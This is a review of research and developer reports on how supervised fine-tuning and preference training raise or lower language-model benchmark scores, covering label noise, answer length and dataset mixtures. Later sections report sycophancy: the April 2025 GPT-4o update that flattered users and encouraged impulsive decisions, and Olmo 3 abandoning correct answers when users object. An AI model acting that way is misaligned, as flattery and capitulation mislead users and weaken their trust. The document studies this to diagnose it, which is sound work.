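SFT on public instruction datasets lowers some of a model's scores. Wrong preference labels can't be the cause, because SFT doesn't use any. But the model copies the length and layout of the answers it is trained on, and how much reasoning they show, along with their content. Because SFT normally comes before preference training, the starting models in preference studies may already have lower scores as a result of it.

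The size of a loss depends on the baseline and the prompt. A model trained only to predict text barely follows instructions, so almost any instruction data raises its score on a test like IFEval, and so raises its average across tests. Many tests put a few solved examples ("shots") before the question to show the model how to lay out its answer, while a zero-shot prompt has none. Some prompts also call for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), and others for only the answer.

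### The early findings

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained Meta's original LLaMA 13B on twelve instruction datasets and compared each result with the base model. Eleven of the twelve raised its zero-shot MMLU score, but six lowered its score on GSM8K, tested with eight worked examples in the prompt, and eight lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, tested with three. Only Self-Instruct, whose answers came from the base GPT-3, lowered the MMLU score, from 42.3 to 30.4. It also lowered the scores on the other four capability benchmarks.

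In *The Poison of Alignment* (2023), Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues tested whether refusals in instruction data lower a model's scores. They combined chats from their company's app with Guanaco, a public dataset, and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture with and without the answers in which the assistant declined to help. The model trained with refusals scored 45.63 on MMLU, about the same as the base model's 45.94, while the model trained without them scored 49.31. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score rose from 32.04 for the base model to 34.28 with refusals and 35.69 without.

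Refusals cannot be the whole cause, because scores on HumanEval and the reading test DROP fell below the raw model's whether or not the training data included refusals. The DROP score fell from 31.57 to 22.61 with refusals and to 28.10 without them. Removing the refusals also cut the data by about a third. Bekbayev and colleagues had noticed that more than one pass over the data made the model worse, so part of the benefit of removing refusals may have come from training less.

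In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on increasing amounts of TÜLU-V2-mix, a collection of 326,154 samples. Its MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard scores rose and then slipped, a decline they called an alignment tax. The finished 7B model still beat the original on all nine of their tests, scoring 49.74 against 45.96 on MMLU, though stopping earlier would have given a better model.

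### Three large mixtures

Newer datasets are bigger, and their answers come from better models. *Fixing It in Post*, by the team that later compared five preference datasets, covers three of them: Tulu (939,000 samples), SmolTalk (1.04 million) and Orca-AgentInstruct. The team trained the base Llama 3.1 8B model on each with identical settings. The table shows results on some of the fourteen benchmarks, with the number of solved examples in the prompt. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

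| Test | Examples | Raw model | Tulu | SmolTalk | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 65.03 | 62.90 | 62.88 | 62.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 32.71 | 28.73 | 31.76 | 31.89 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3 | 46.48 | 39.06 | 45.50 | 45.74 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 54.69 | 54.61 | 59.04 | 53.07 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 76.87 | 76.64 | 77.19 | 71.19 |
| IFEval | 0 | 12.45 | 74.09 | 74.51 | 57.73 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 50.64 | 74.37 | 74.75 | 60.58 |
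| Average of 14 | | 41.74 | 50.32 | 51.38 | 47.72 |

All three mixtures raised the average score, by 5.98 to 9.64 points, but lowered scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. With Tulu, the whole gain came from five tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding, and scores on the other nine tests fell by an average of 1.3 points. With SmolTalk, scores on the same nine rose by an average of 1.0 point, so instruction training does not necessarily lower the average on those tests.

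The losses also depended on the model. When the team repeated the experiment on SmolLM2 1.7B, all three mixtures raised the BIG-Bench Hard score. But Tulu lowered the ARC-Challenge score from 51.54 to 44.54, after leaving it roughly unchanged on Llama.

The team had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate every sample of Tulu and SmolTalk, and it rated more than 80% of the prompts in each as good or excellent. The clearest differences were in subject matter and conversation length. Mathematics made up 36% of Tulu and 23% of SmolTalk, and 95% of Tulu's conversations had a single exchange, compared with 30% of SmolTalk's. The team then selected highly rated samples from both, keeping a balance of tasks, to make a smaller mixture called TuluTalk. Training on TuluTalk gave the best average score, 51.62, but Llama still scored below the raw model on MMLU (63.91) and BIG-Bench Hard (43.50).

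The effect of adding more data depended on the dataset. A sample of about 100,000 Tulu conversations lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score to 42.32, and the full set lowered it further, to 39.06, much like the late decline that Fu and colleagues saw. With SmolTalk, the score was higher for the full set (45.50) than for the sample (42.39).

### Training a model that is already tuned

A model already trained as an assistant has much less to gain from instruction data than a raw model, and its average score often falls. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes further SFT on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose average score was 39.00 at the start. Every public dataset in the comparison lowered that score, with the worst losses on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on instruction data reconstructed from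 the model itself gave 39.21, which is too small a rise to count as an improvement but shows that further SFT need not do harm. The paper attributes the losses to the mix of tasks, since many public datasets contain a lot of generic conversation and little hard reasoning.

In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), most public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen assistants also score lower overall than the assistants they came from. General capability fell most, by an average of 9.5 points for the Llama models and 9.2 for the Qwen models. Each model had its own data and settings, so the results show how common losses are but not which datasets caused them.

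### Safety data and reasoning models

The largest losses from a small dataset come from safety training. Training a model to write out long reasoning before it answers tends to weaken its refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's scores fall when SFT is used to restore them. They trained s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable answers.

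They did this with two datasets, both of which keep the model's usual format of a marked thinking part followed by a marked answer. In SafeChain, a public dataset, the thinking is several paragraphs long and varies by question. In DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues built, the thinking is always "I should not answer this question!" They ran the reasoning tests in a standard evaluation package and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

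| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, the starting model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below Qwen's score before it was trained to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points. Both datasets teach the model to decline, so refusals alone do not explain such a large gap, although the SafeChain model also declined less often. Five passes over DirectRefusal's one-line thoughts may have taught the model to cut its thinking short on every question, or the model may have started refusing some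 of the test questions. Counting its refusals and measuring the length of its thinking on GPQA would distinguish between these explanations.

Brevity alone may not be the problem. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. DirectRefusal is an extreme case because its thinking is the same in every example.

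The data's similarity to the model's own writing also seems to matter. SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on it, or two questions out of 198. LIMO-32B, a reasoning model built on the same Qwen model, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers did not improve. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training on data close to a model's own output lowers its scores less, though the DeepSeek model's safety improved only modestly, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

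All of these score drops followed SFT, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses SFT only as a warm-up, then trains with rewards that a program can check. This is meant to improve safety without reducing general ability.

### Weak answers, lost habits or forgetting

A model trained to imitate answers worse than its own should get worse, and the Self-Instruct result is consistent with that. So is an experiment in which SFT on weak models' answers hurt a model while DPO on the same pairs helped it. But weak answers don't explain every decline, because the late decline remained when Fu and colleagues kept only the samples that an automatic quality rater scored highly.

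Training on good answers can harm a model if they are unlike what it would write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the given wording as the only correct one. If an answer continues with "Therefore" where the model would often have written "So", training makes "So" less likely, although nothing was wrong with it. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the model its own teacher. The teacher is given the question and the reference answer. The student, given only the question, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token along the reference answer, so sensible alternatives keep some of their probability. This gave higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary SFT and generally smaller losses on other benchmarks. Both methods used the same reference answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

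Many apparent losses of ability are changes in how the model writes its answers. The clearest case is a 7B LLaMA model that Wang and colleagues trained on SuperNI, a dataset whose answers average 39 tokens. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 32.2 to 37.4 when the prompt called for the answer alone, but fell from 33.0 to 3.3 when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program looked for the words "So the answer is" and otherwise compared the entire response with the correct answer, so a model that didn't use those words could easily score zero. Training the 13B model on ShareGPT, which has long conversational answers, had the reverse effect: the score with reasoning rose slightly to 40.4, while the score for bare answers fell from 37.1 to 23.1. The 13B model trained on SuperNI doesn't fit this pattern, because it did badly with both prompts.

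Answer length may also explain why eight of Wang and colleagues' twelve datasets lowered scores on TyDiQA, which asks questions in eleven languages. TyDiQA measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses points. Wang and colleagues suspected instead that training mostly on English had made the model forget some of its other languages. Yet Open Assistant, which contains conversations in many languages, lowered the score from 43.2 to 33.4, while SuperNI, which has short answers, raised it to 50.2.

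*InstructReplay* (2026) measured such a change directly in three assistants after SFT on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. Their typical responses to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20, and their solutions to MATH-500 problems from 242 to 42. One model, asked for a letter, wrote a single sentence. On questions that the starting model had answered correctly, the tuned models failed less than 20% of the time when their response was within 25% of the original length, and far more often when it was much shorter or longer. Scores fell far less on knowledge tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, which don't require it to write anything.

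Some of the decline may be real forgetting. MMLU scores fell by two points after training on each of the three mixtures in *Fixing It in Post*, and writing habits are an unlikely cause because the usual software for that test only compares the probabilities of the answer letters. But lost pretraining knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of the late decline, because Fu and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of pretraining text during SFT and it hardly helped. Mixing in such text did help when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO.

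They blame the quirks of the dataset instead. Early in training, the model improved about equally on the training samples and on samples held back from training. By the end, it was improving almost twenty times as fast on the training samples. That ratio is weak evidence, since it grows whenever progress on the held-back samples stalls, even if nothing is doing harm. Their remedy provides better evidence. They trained four models on a quarter of the data each and averaged the parameters, which should cancel quirks peculiar to one quarter. The averaged model scored 44.46 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 42.78 for ordinary SFT on all the data.

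### Base models that beat their tuned versions

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight base models with the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. On zero-shot GSM8K, the base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, by 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. The scores are pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. The table shows six of the pairs.

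| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gap for Llama 3 70B shrinks to 3.86 points, and two of the large gaps reverse. Eight examples are too few to teach a model grade-school arithmetic, so the tuned models already had the ability but didn't show it in the zero-shot test.

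The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted their answers. The zero-shot scores seem to reflect this difference in testing, because the tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters beats the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion, by 17 points. Four otherwise very different models also score between 67 and 70, which suggests that the same problem limited them all.

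Allowing 20 attempts per problem also favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its attempts with different first tokens, which produces varied solutions, but sampled from the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, here 20, and rescales the results. A token twice as likely as its rival therefore becomes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely, so the 20 attempts are nearly identical. Varied attempts greatly increase the score on this measure. For example, a model with a one-in-five chance on each of 20 independent attempts solves $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 99%, of the problems.

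Even the choice of grading program can create a gap. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B led by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another that was better at recognising some equivalent answers. Base models also did better in most cases on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. However, the published scores for two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

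In some other tests, tuning did not lower scores. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of population statistics in base and tuned versions from six model families, including Llama 3 70B, and the tuned version scores at least as high in every family. On several tasks the base version scored zero and the tuned version scored higher, which may again reflect the form of the answers more than the model's knowledge.

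Munjal and colleagues don't say which part of instruction tuning caused the differences. A company's tuned release has usually gone through SFT on unpublished data, preference training and often reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the base model can't show the effect of any one public dataset. Measuring that effect would require training the base model on the dataset alone and testing it before and after with the same prompts, sampling and grading.

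## What model developers report from their own training runs

Developers who test a model after each stage of training can see which stage lowered a score, but outsiders rarely can, because a finished release combines all the stages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, have both published scores from partway through their own training. These are case reports, because the teams ran the comparisons they needed to release a good model.

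### Several passes over the same pairs

Tunstall and colleagues, who built Zephyr at Hugging Face, noticed that the model ranked all its training pairs correctly after one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback, a sign that it was memorizing them. Further passes did not hurt its chat scores, and the best version was trained with one pass of SFT and three of DPO. But when SFT had run for more than one pass, longer DPO training made the model worse. The paper gives MMLU and similar scores only for the finished model, so a loss of knowledge or reasoning during DPO could have gone unnoticed.

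A year later, the Allen Institute tried UltraFeedback on an early version of its Tülu 3 model and tested a wider range of abilities. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists eleven runs with different methods and settings. The average score fell in eight of them, stayed level in one and rose in only two. Six of the runs used length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's gain by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$m = \beta\left(\frac{g(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{g(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

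In ordinary DPO, making every token 1% more probable adds four times as much to the margin for a 400-token answer as for a 100-token one. Dividing by length removes the longer answer's advantage. The gains are then per-token averages, which are much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger.

| Method | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
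| Ordinary DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The other four runs, two with PPO and two with a DPO variant called SimPO, all ended below the starting model.

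All of these runs used the same dataset, so its quality alone can't explain the losses. With $\beta$ at 5 and the higher learning rate, one pass over the data raised the average by 1.6 points, but three passes lowered it by 2.3. Lowering the learning rate or raising $\beta$, both of which keep the model closer to where it started, removed most or all of the loss from three passes. Each result comes from a single run. However, five SFT runs of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with different random seeds differed by only 0.3 points, so a gap of almost four points is unlikely to be noise.

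The ordinary DPO run used the same learning rate, $\beta$, batch size and number of passes as Zephyr, and it lowered the average score by half a point. Zephyr's recipe may therefore have made Zephyr worse at something its chat tests didn't measure, though the two runs started from different models.

The best training settings also depend on the preference pairs, so comparing datasets at only one setting can favor the wrong one. When the *Tulu 3* team trained a 70-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the mixture of pairs they eventually chose scored 71.14, while another scored 72.74. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the chosen mixture scored 74.35 and the other scored 71.17.

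### Adding more pairs

More preference pairs helped Tülu 3 when they came with new prompts. The team also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without new prompts, by pairing the four answers to each prompt in more ways. The average score stayed about the same, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP fell slightly.

Pairs aimed at a particular skill often failed to improve it. *Tulu 3* describes three sets of synthetic pairs, for mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. The mathematics and coding sets did not raise scores in those subjects and slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out. The instruction-following set raised IFEval scores.

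For another instruction-following set, the team used a program to check whether each chosen answer obeyed its instructions, and kept about 26,000 of more than 66,000 pairs. Training on the checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average score. The final mixture contains the unchecked version.

Many of these differences are too small to trust. Adding instruction-following pairs to the best trial mixture lowered the average from 62.27 to 61.99, and adding conversations with unused prompts lowered it to 61.55. But the same table lists two mixtures with identical ingredients that scored 62.27 and 61.25, a larger gap than either drop.

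*Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the Allen Institute's next family of models, reports that increasing the share of coding prompts in the preference data lowered the model's coding scores. The developers say this happened because a prompt's subject does not determine how the two answers differ. A coding prompt may produce two working programs, one with longer comments, and such a pair teaches the model to write comments. In Code-Preference-Pairs, which did raise coding scores, the rejected program always contains a bug.

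Olmo 3 also reports that the best number of pairs varied by task. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The model saw each pair once, so more pairs also meant more training steps, which may have caused the decline. The developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

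### Good answers with too little contrast

The Olmo 3 team tried to modernize the UltraFeedback method by using newer models to write the answers and a newer GPT model to judge them. The results were no better than with the preference data from their previous model, OLMo 2. The table shows the average score across nine tests and the individual scores for four of them, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

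| Training pairs | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 17.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer answers and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| + weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 18.2 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| + worst answer always rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
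| Large model against small model | 57.6 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 | 66.9 | 21.1 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The averages for the OLMo 2 pairs and the newer ones are almost equal only because of AlpacaEval, which an LLM judge scores. The average of the other eight tests is 58.1 for the OLMo 2 pairs and 56.4 for the newer ones. Both sets also left the model worse at LiveCodeBench than it was before preference training.

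*Olmo 3* suggests that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality. The team then made the rejected answers worse, first by always including weak models and then by always rejecting the lowest-rated answer. Each change raised the average score, and the LiveCodeBench score recovered to slightly above its starting level. These results support the explanation, although the team never measured how much the answers differed in quality.

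For the other kind of pair, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The developers also used this recipe for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered all ten test scores and cut the average from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B had outscored the starting model on every test. The developers conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already trained on. DPO on the full pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

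Tunstall and colleagues had seen something similar with Zephyr. An extra pass of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 85.65% to 78.54%, while DPO on the pairs brought it to 86.07%.

Even the final Olmo 3 preference data lowered some scores. These are examples from the released models, where the last column follows reinforcement learning, much of it with rewards that a program can check:

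| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 |
| Instruct 7B | LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Instruct 32B | Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Most scores rose during DPO, some by a lot. The 7B Instruct model, for example, went from 51.0 to 69.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. Reinforcement learning then raised most of the scores that had fallen above their pre-DPO levels, so the final scores alone don't show those drops. The 32B model's safety score is an exception.

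### Choosing shorter answers over higher scores

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, which large models tend to write. In about a fifth of the Olmo 3 preference pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers, in addition to whatever else it learns from them.

The *Olmo 3* team used length-normalized DPO and also filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs for the Instruct models, keeping only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model trained on the filtered data wrote much less and scored lower on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH. The team accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves.

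The model that wrote shorter responses did better after reinforcement learning. At the 7B size, that stage limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, and the developers think a concise model makes better use of such a limit. So a lower score right after preference training may not predict a worse finished model.

### A long-context loss and a merged model

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a drop in performance that appeared after preference training but probably began earlier. The 3-billion-parameter model can answer directly or reason first. For direct answers, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data, and for reasoning they generated preference pairs with the same two Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3. They trained with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable.

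Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas, but fell on RULER, which tests how well a model uses information in very long texts. The developers attributed the fall to an earlier stage, when the model trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data. They also noted that the preference data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens, while the model was meant to handle 128,000. They did not blame the content of the pairs. The post gives no RULER scores for the separate stages, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

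They repaired the loss by merging models, which means averaging their parameters. First they averaged several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from preference training into one, $\theta_{\text{pref}}$. Then they mixed in a little of an earlier checkpoint that was good at long texts, $\theta_{\text{early}}$:

$$\theta = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{early}}$$

The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and, according to Hugging Face, still performed well on a wide range of tasks. The repair required no further training, but the cause remains unclear because merging moves every parameter a tenth of the way back towards the earlier checkpoint and so partly undoes all the training in between.

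Merging is less useful when there is no particular drop in performance to repair. *Tulu 3* merged SFT models trained with different random seeds, and the best merged models scored 60.2 and 72.5, compared with 60.1 and 72.6 for the best single runs.

### Giving in to a mistaken user

Developers can also miss a loss because they don't test for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 by outside researchers. They asked the 7B Instruct model 1,000 MMLU questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers, for example by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and reinforcement learning left the rate about the same. Yet its ordinary MMLU score rose from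 67.1 to 69.1 during DPO.

The pairs written by the large and small Qwen3 models caused most of the increase. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the effect must come from which model's answers the training favoured. The large Qwen3 model was itself 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in. Swapping the labels does not solve the problem, because it also trains the model to prefer answers that are weaker in every other respect.

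The data contains almost nothing that resembles the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and the chosen answer never wrongly gives in. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect.

The same recipe had the same effect on Tülu 3. DPO made the released 8B model slightly less likely to give in. But when Blank and colleagues kept the DPO prompts and replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate of giving in more than doubled. This is strong evidence that a synthetic preference dataset can make a model worse in a way that ordinary benchmarks miss.

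### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The case did not involve synthetic preference data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to make GPT‑4o more sycophantic. One was a new reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

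The ratings came from people, so the case is not evidence that labels from language models do harm. But it shows that people's preferences can push a model in the same bad direction, and that the usual checks may not catch it. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

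### What such reports leave out

Developers often change several things at once. OpenAI's update also altered how the model used memory and newer data. The Olmo 3 comparisons were more careful, but the team still replaced the answering models and the judge together, so the results don't show which replacement cancelled the expected gain.

Reports on a finished model also focus on what worked. For *Olmo 3*, developers assembled nine candidate mixtures of prompts by hand and chose the final one by its results. Outsiders don't know how many failed runs a company left unreported. Because developers choose their data by its scores on their own tests, any remaining harm is more likely to be in abilities those tests don't cover.

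The largest developers do not release their preference data. Blank and colleagues could retrain Olmo 3 with swapped labels because the Allen Institute had published the preference pairs and the model from each training stage. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4o, so the company's account of what went wrong remains untested.

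## Experiments that change the labels or the quality of the answers

Public datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one trains a better model. To test one cause, researchers take a single collection of pairs, change only the labels or only the quality of the answers, and retrain. In these experiments, DPO tolerates a surprisingly large share of randomly wrong labels, at least when judges and reward models score the result. But weak chosen answers can lower a benchmark score even when the labels are right.

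### Mistakes in released datasets

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found a mistake in UltraFeedback by sorting the pairs by the chosen answer's score and reading the highest-scoring ones. Some answers had the maximum overall score of 10 but a very negative critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the dataset's 64,000 prompts if each example is a separate prompt.

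The mistake affected Zephyr. The Zephyr paper describes choosing the answer with the highest mean score, but according to Argilla, the training data relied on the overall score from GPT-4's critiques. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four aspect ratings, the chosen answer changed in about half of them. That is far more than 3%, so most of the changes did not correct the mistake. When several answers are good, two scoring methods can easily rank different ones first.

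Argilla then trained a model called Notus from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint with Zephyr's recipe, so that only the preference data differed.

| Test | Zephyr (overall score) | Notus (mean of aspects) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag | 84.36 | 84.78 |
| WinoGrande | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| DROP | 9.66 | 8.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
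| Average of the seven | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.60 | 91.42 |

Both models had trained on TruthfulQA's questions, so their scores on it mean little. The average across the other benchmarks rose from 51.3 with the old pairs to 52.6 with the new ones. The new pairs made more difference to knowledge and reasoning than to chat, where the AlpacaEval win rate rose by less than a point and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.34 to 7.30. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says the Hugging Face team ran its own experiment to check the new pairing, but gives no scores from it.

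Each model comes from a single training run. Many other pairs changed along with the repaired examples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the repairs. It also leaves out the SFT checkpoint, so it does not show whether the old pairs made Zephyr worse than it was before DPO or only improved it less than the new pairs did.

Intel's Orca Pairs dataset had a different weakness. It assumed, without checking, that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo was the better one in every pair. In *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*, Argilla shuffled the answers in all 12,859 pairs, to avoid favouring one position, and had GPT-4-turbo rate them. It rated the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs (16%) and the two answers equally in about 4,000 (31%).

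Argilla swapped the labels of the first group and dropped the ties, the pairs whose chosen answer scored below 8, and the pairs whose prompt closely matched a GSM8K training question. This left 5,922 pairs. Argilla reports that a model trained on these did better than the same model trained on all the original pairs, but the tutorial gives no scores. Because the cleaning changed several things at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of swapping the labels.

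### Flipping labels at random

To find out how many wrong labels it takes to harm a model, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, created such data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on existing preferences and treated its rankings as correct. They used SFT to train a much smaller model, T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, then had it generate eight answers to each prompt and grouped these at random into four pairs.

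They labelled the pairs with the reward model, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the small model on them with DPO. The score was the percentage of test prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. A score below 50% means training made the model worse by this measure.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model. Its win rate fell below 50% only when half the labels were wrong, which is equivalent to labelling at random.

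The DPO loss helps explain this tolerance. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $m$ be the margin in favour of the answer that is really better. The average loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

At the start of training $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = 0.5$, so the slope is $-(0.5-\varepsilon)$. With 20% of the labels wrong, the push towards better answers is at 60% of full strength, and with 45% wrong it is at 10%. It falls to zero at 50% and reverses above that. A win rate measures how often answers are better but not by how much, which may be why it changes so little until the push is almost zero.

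This calculation assumes that the model learns only what the labels have in common. With enough training, it can also memorize individual pairs, and then the wrong labels matter more. Suppose the model already ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair has a weight of $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$, while a wrongly labelled one has a weight of $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, their combined weight is about twice that of the other 90%.

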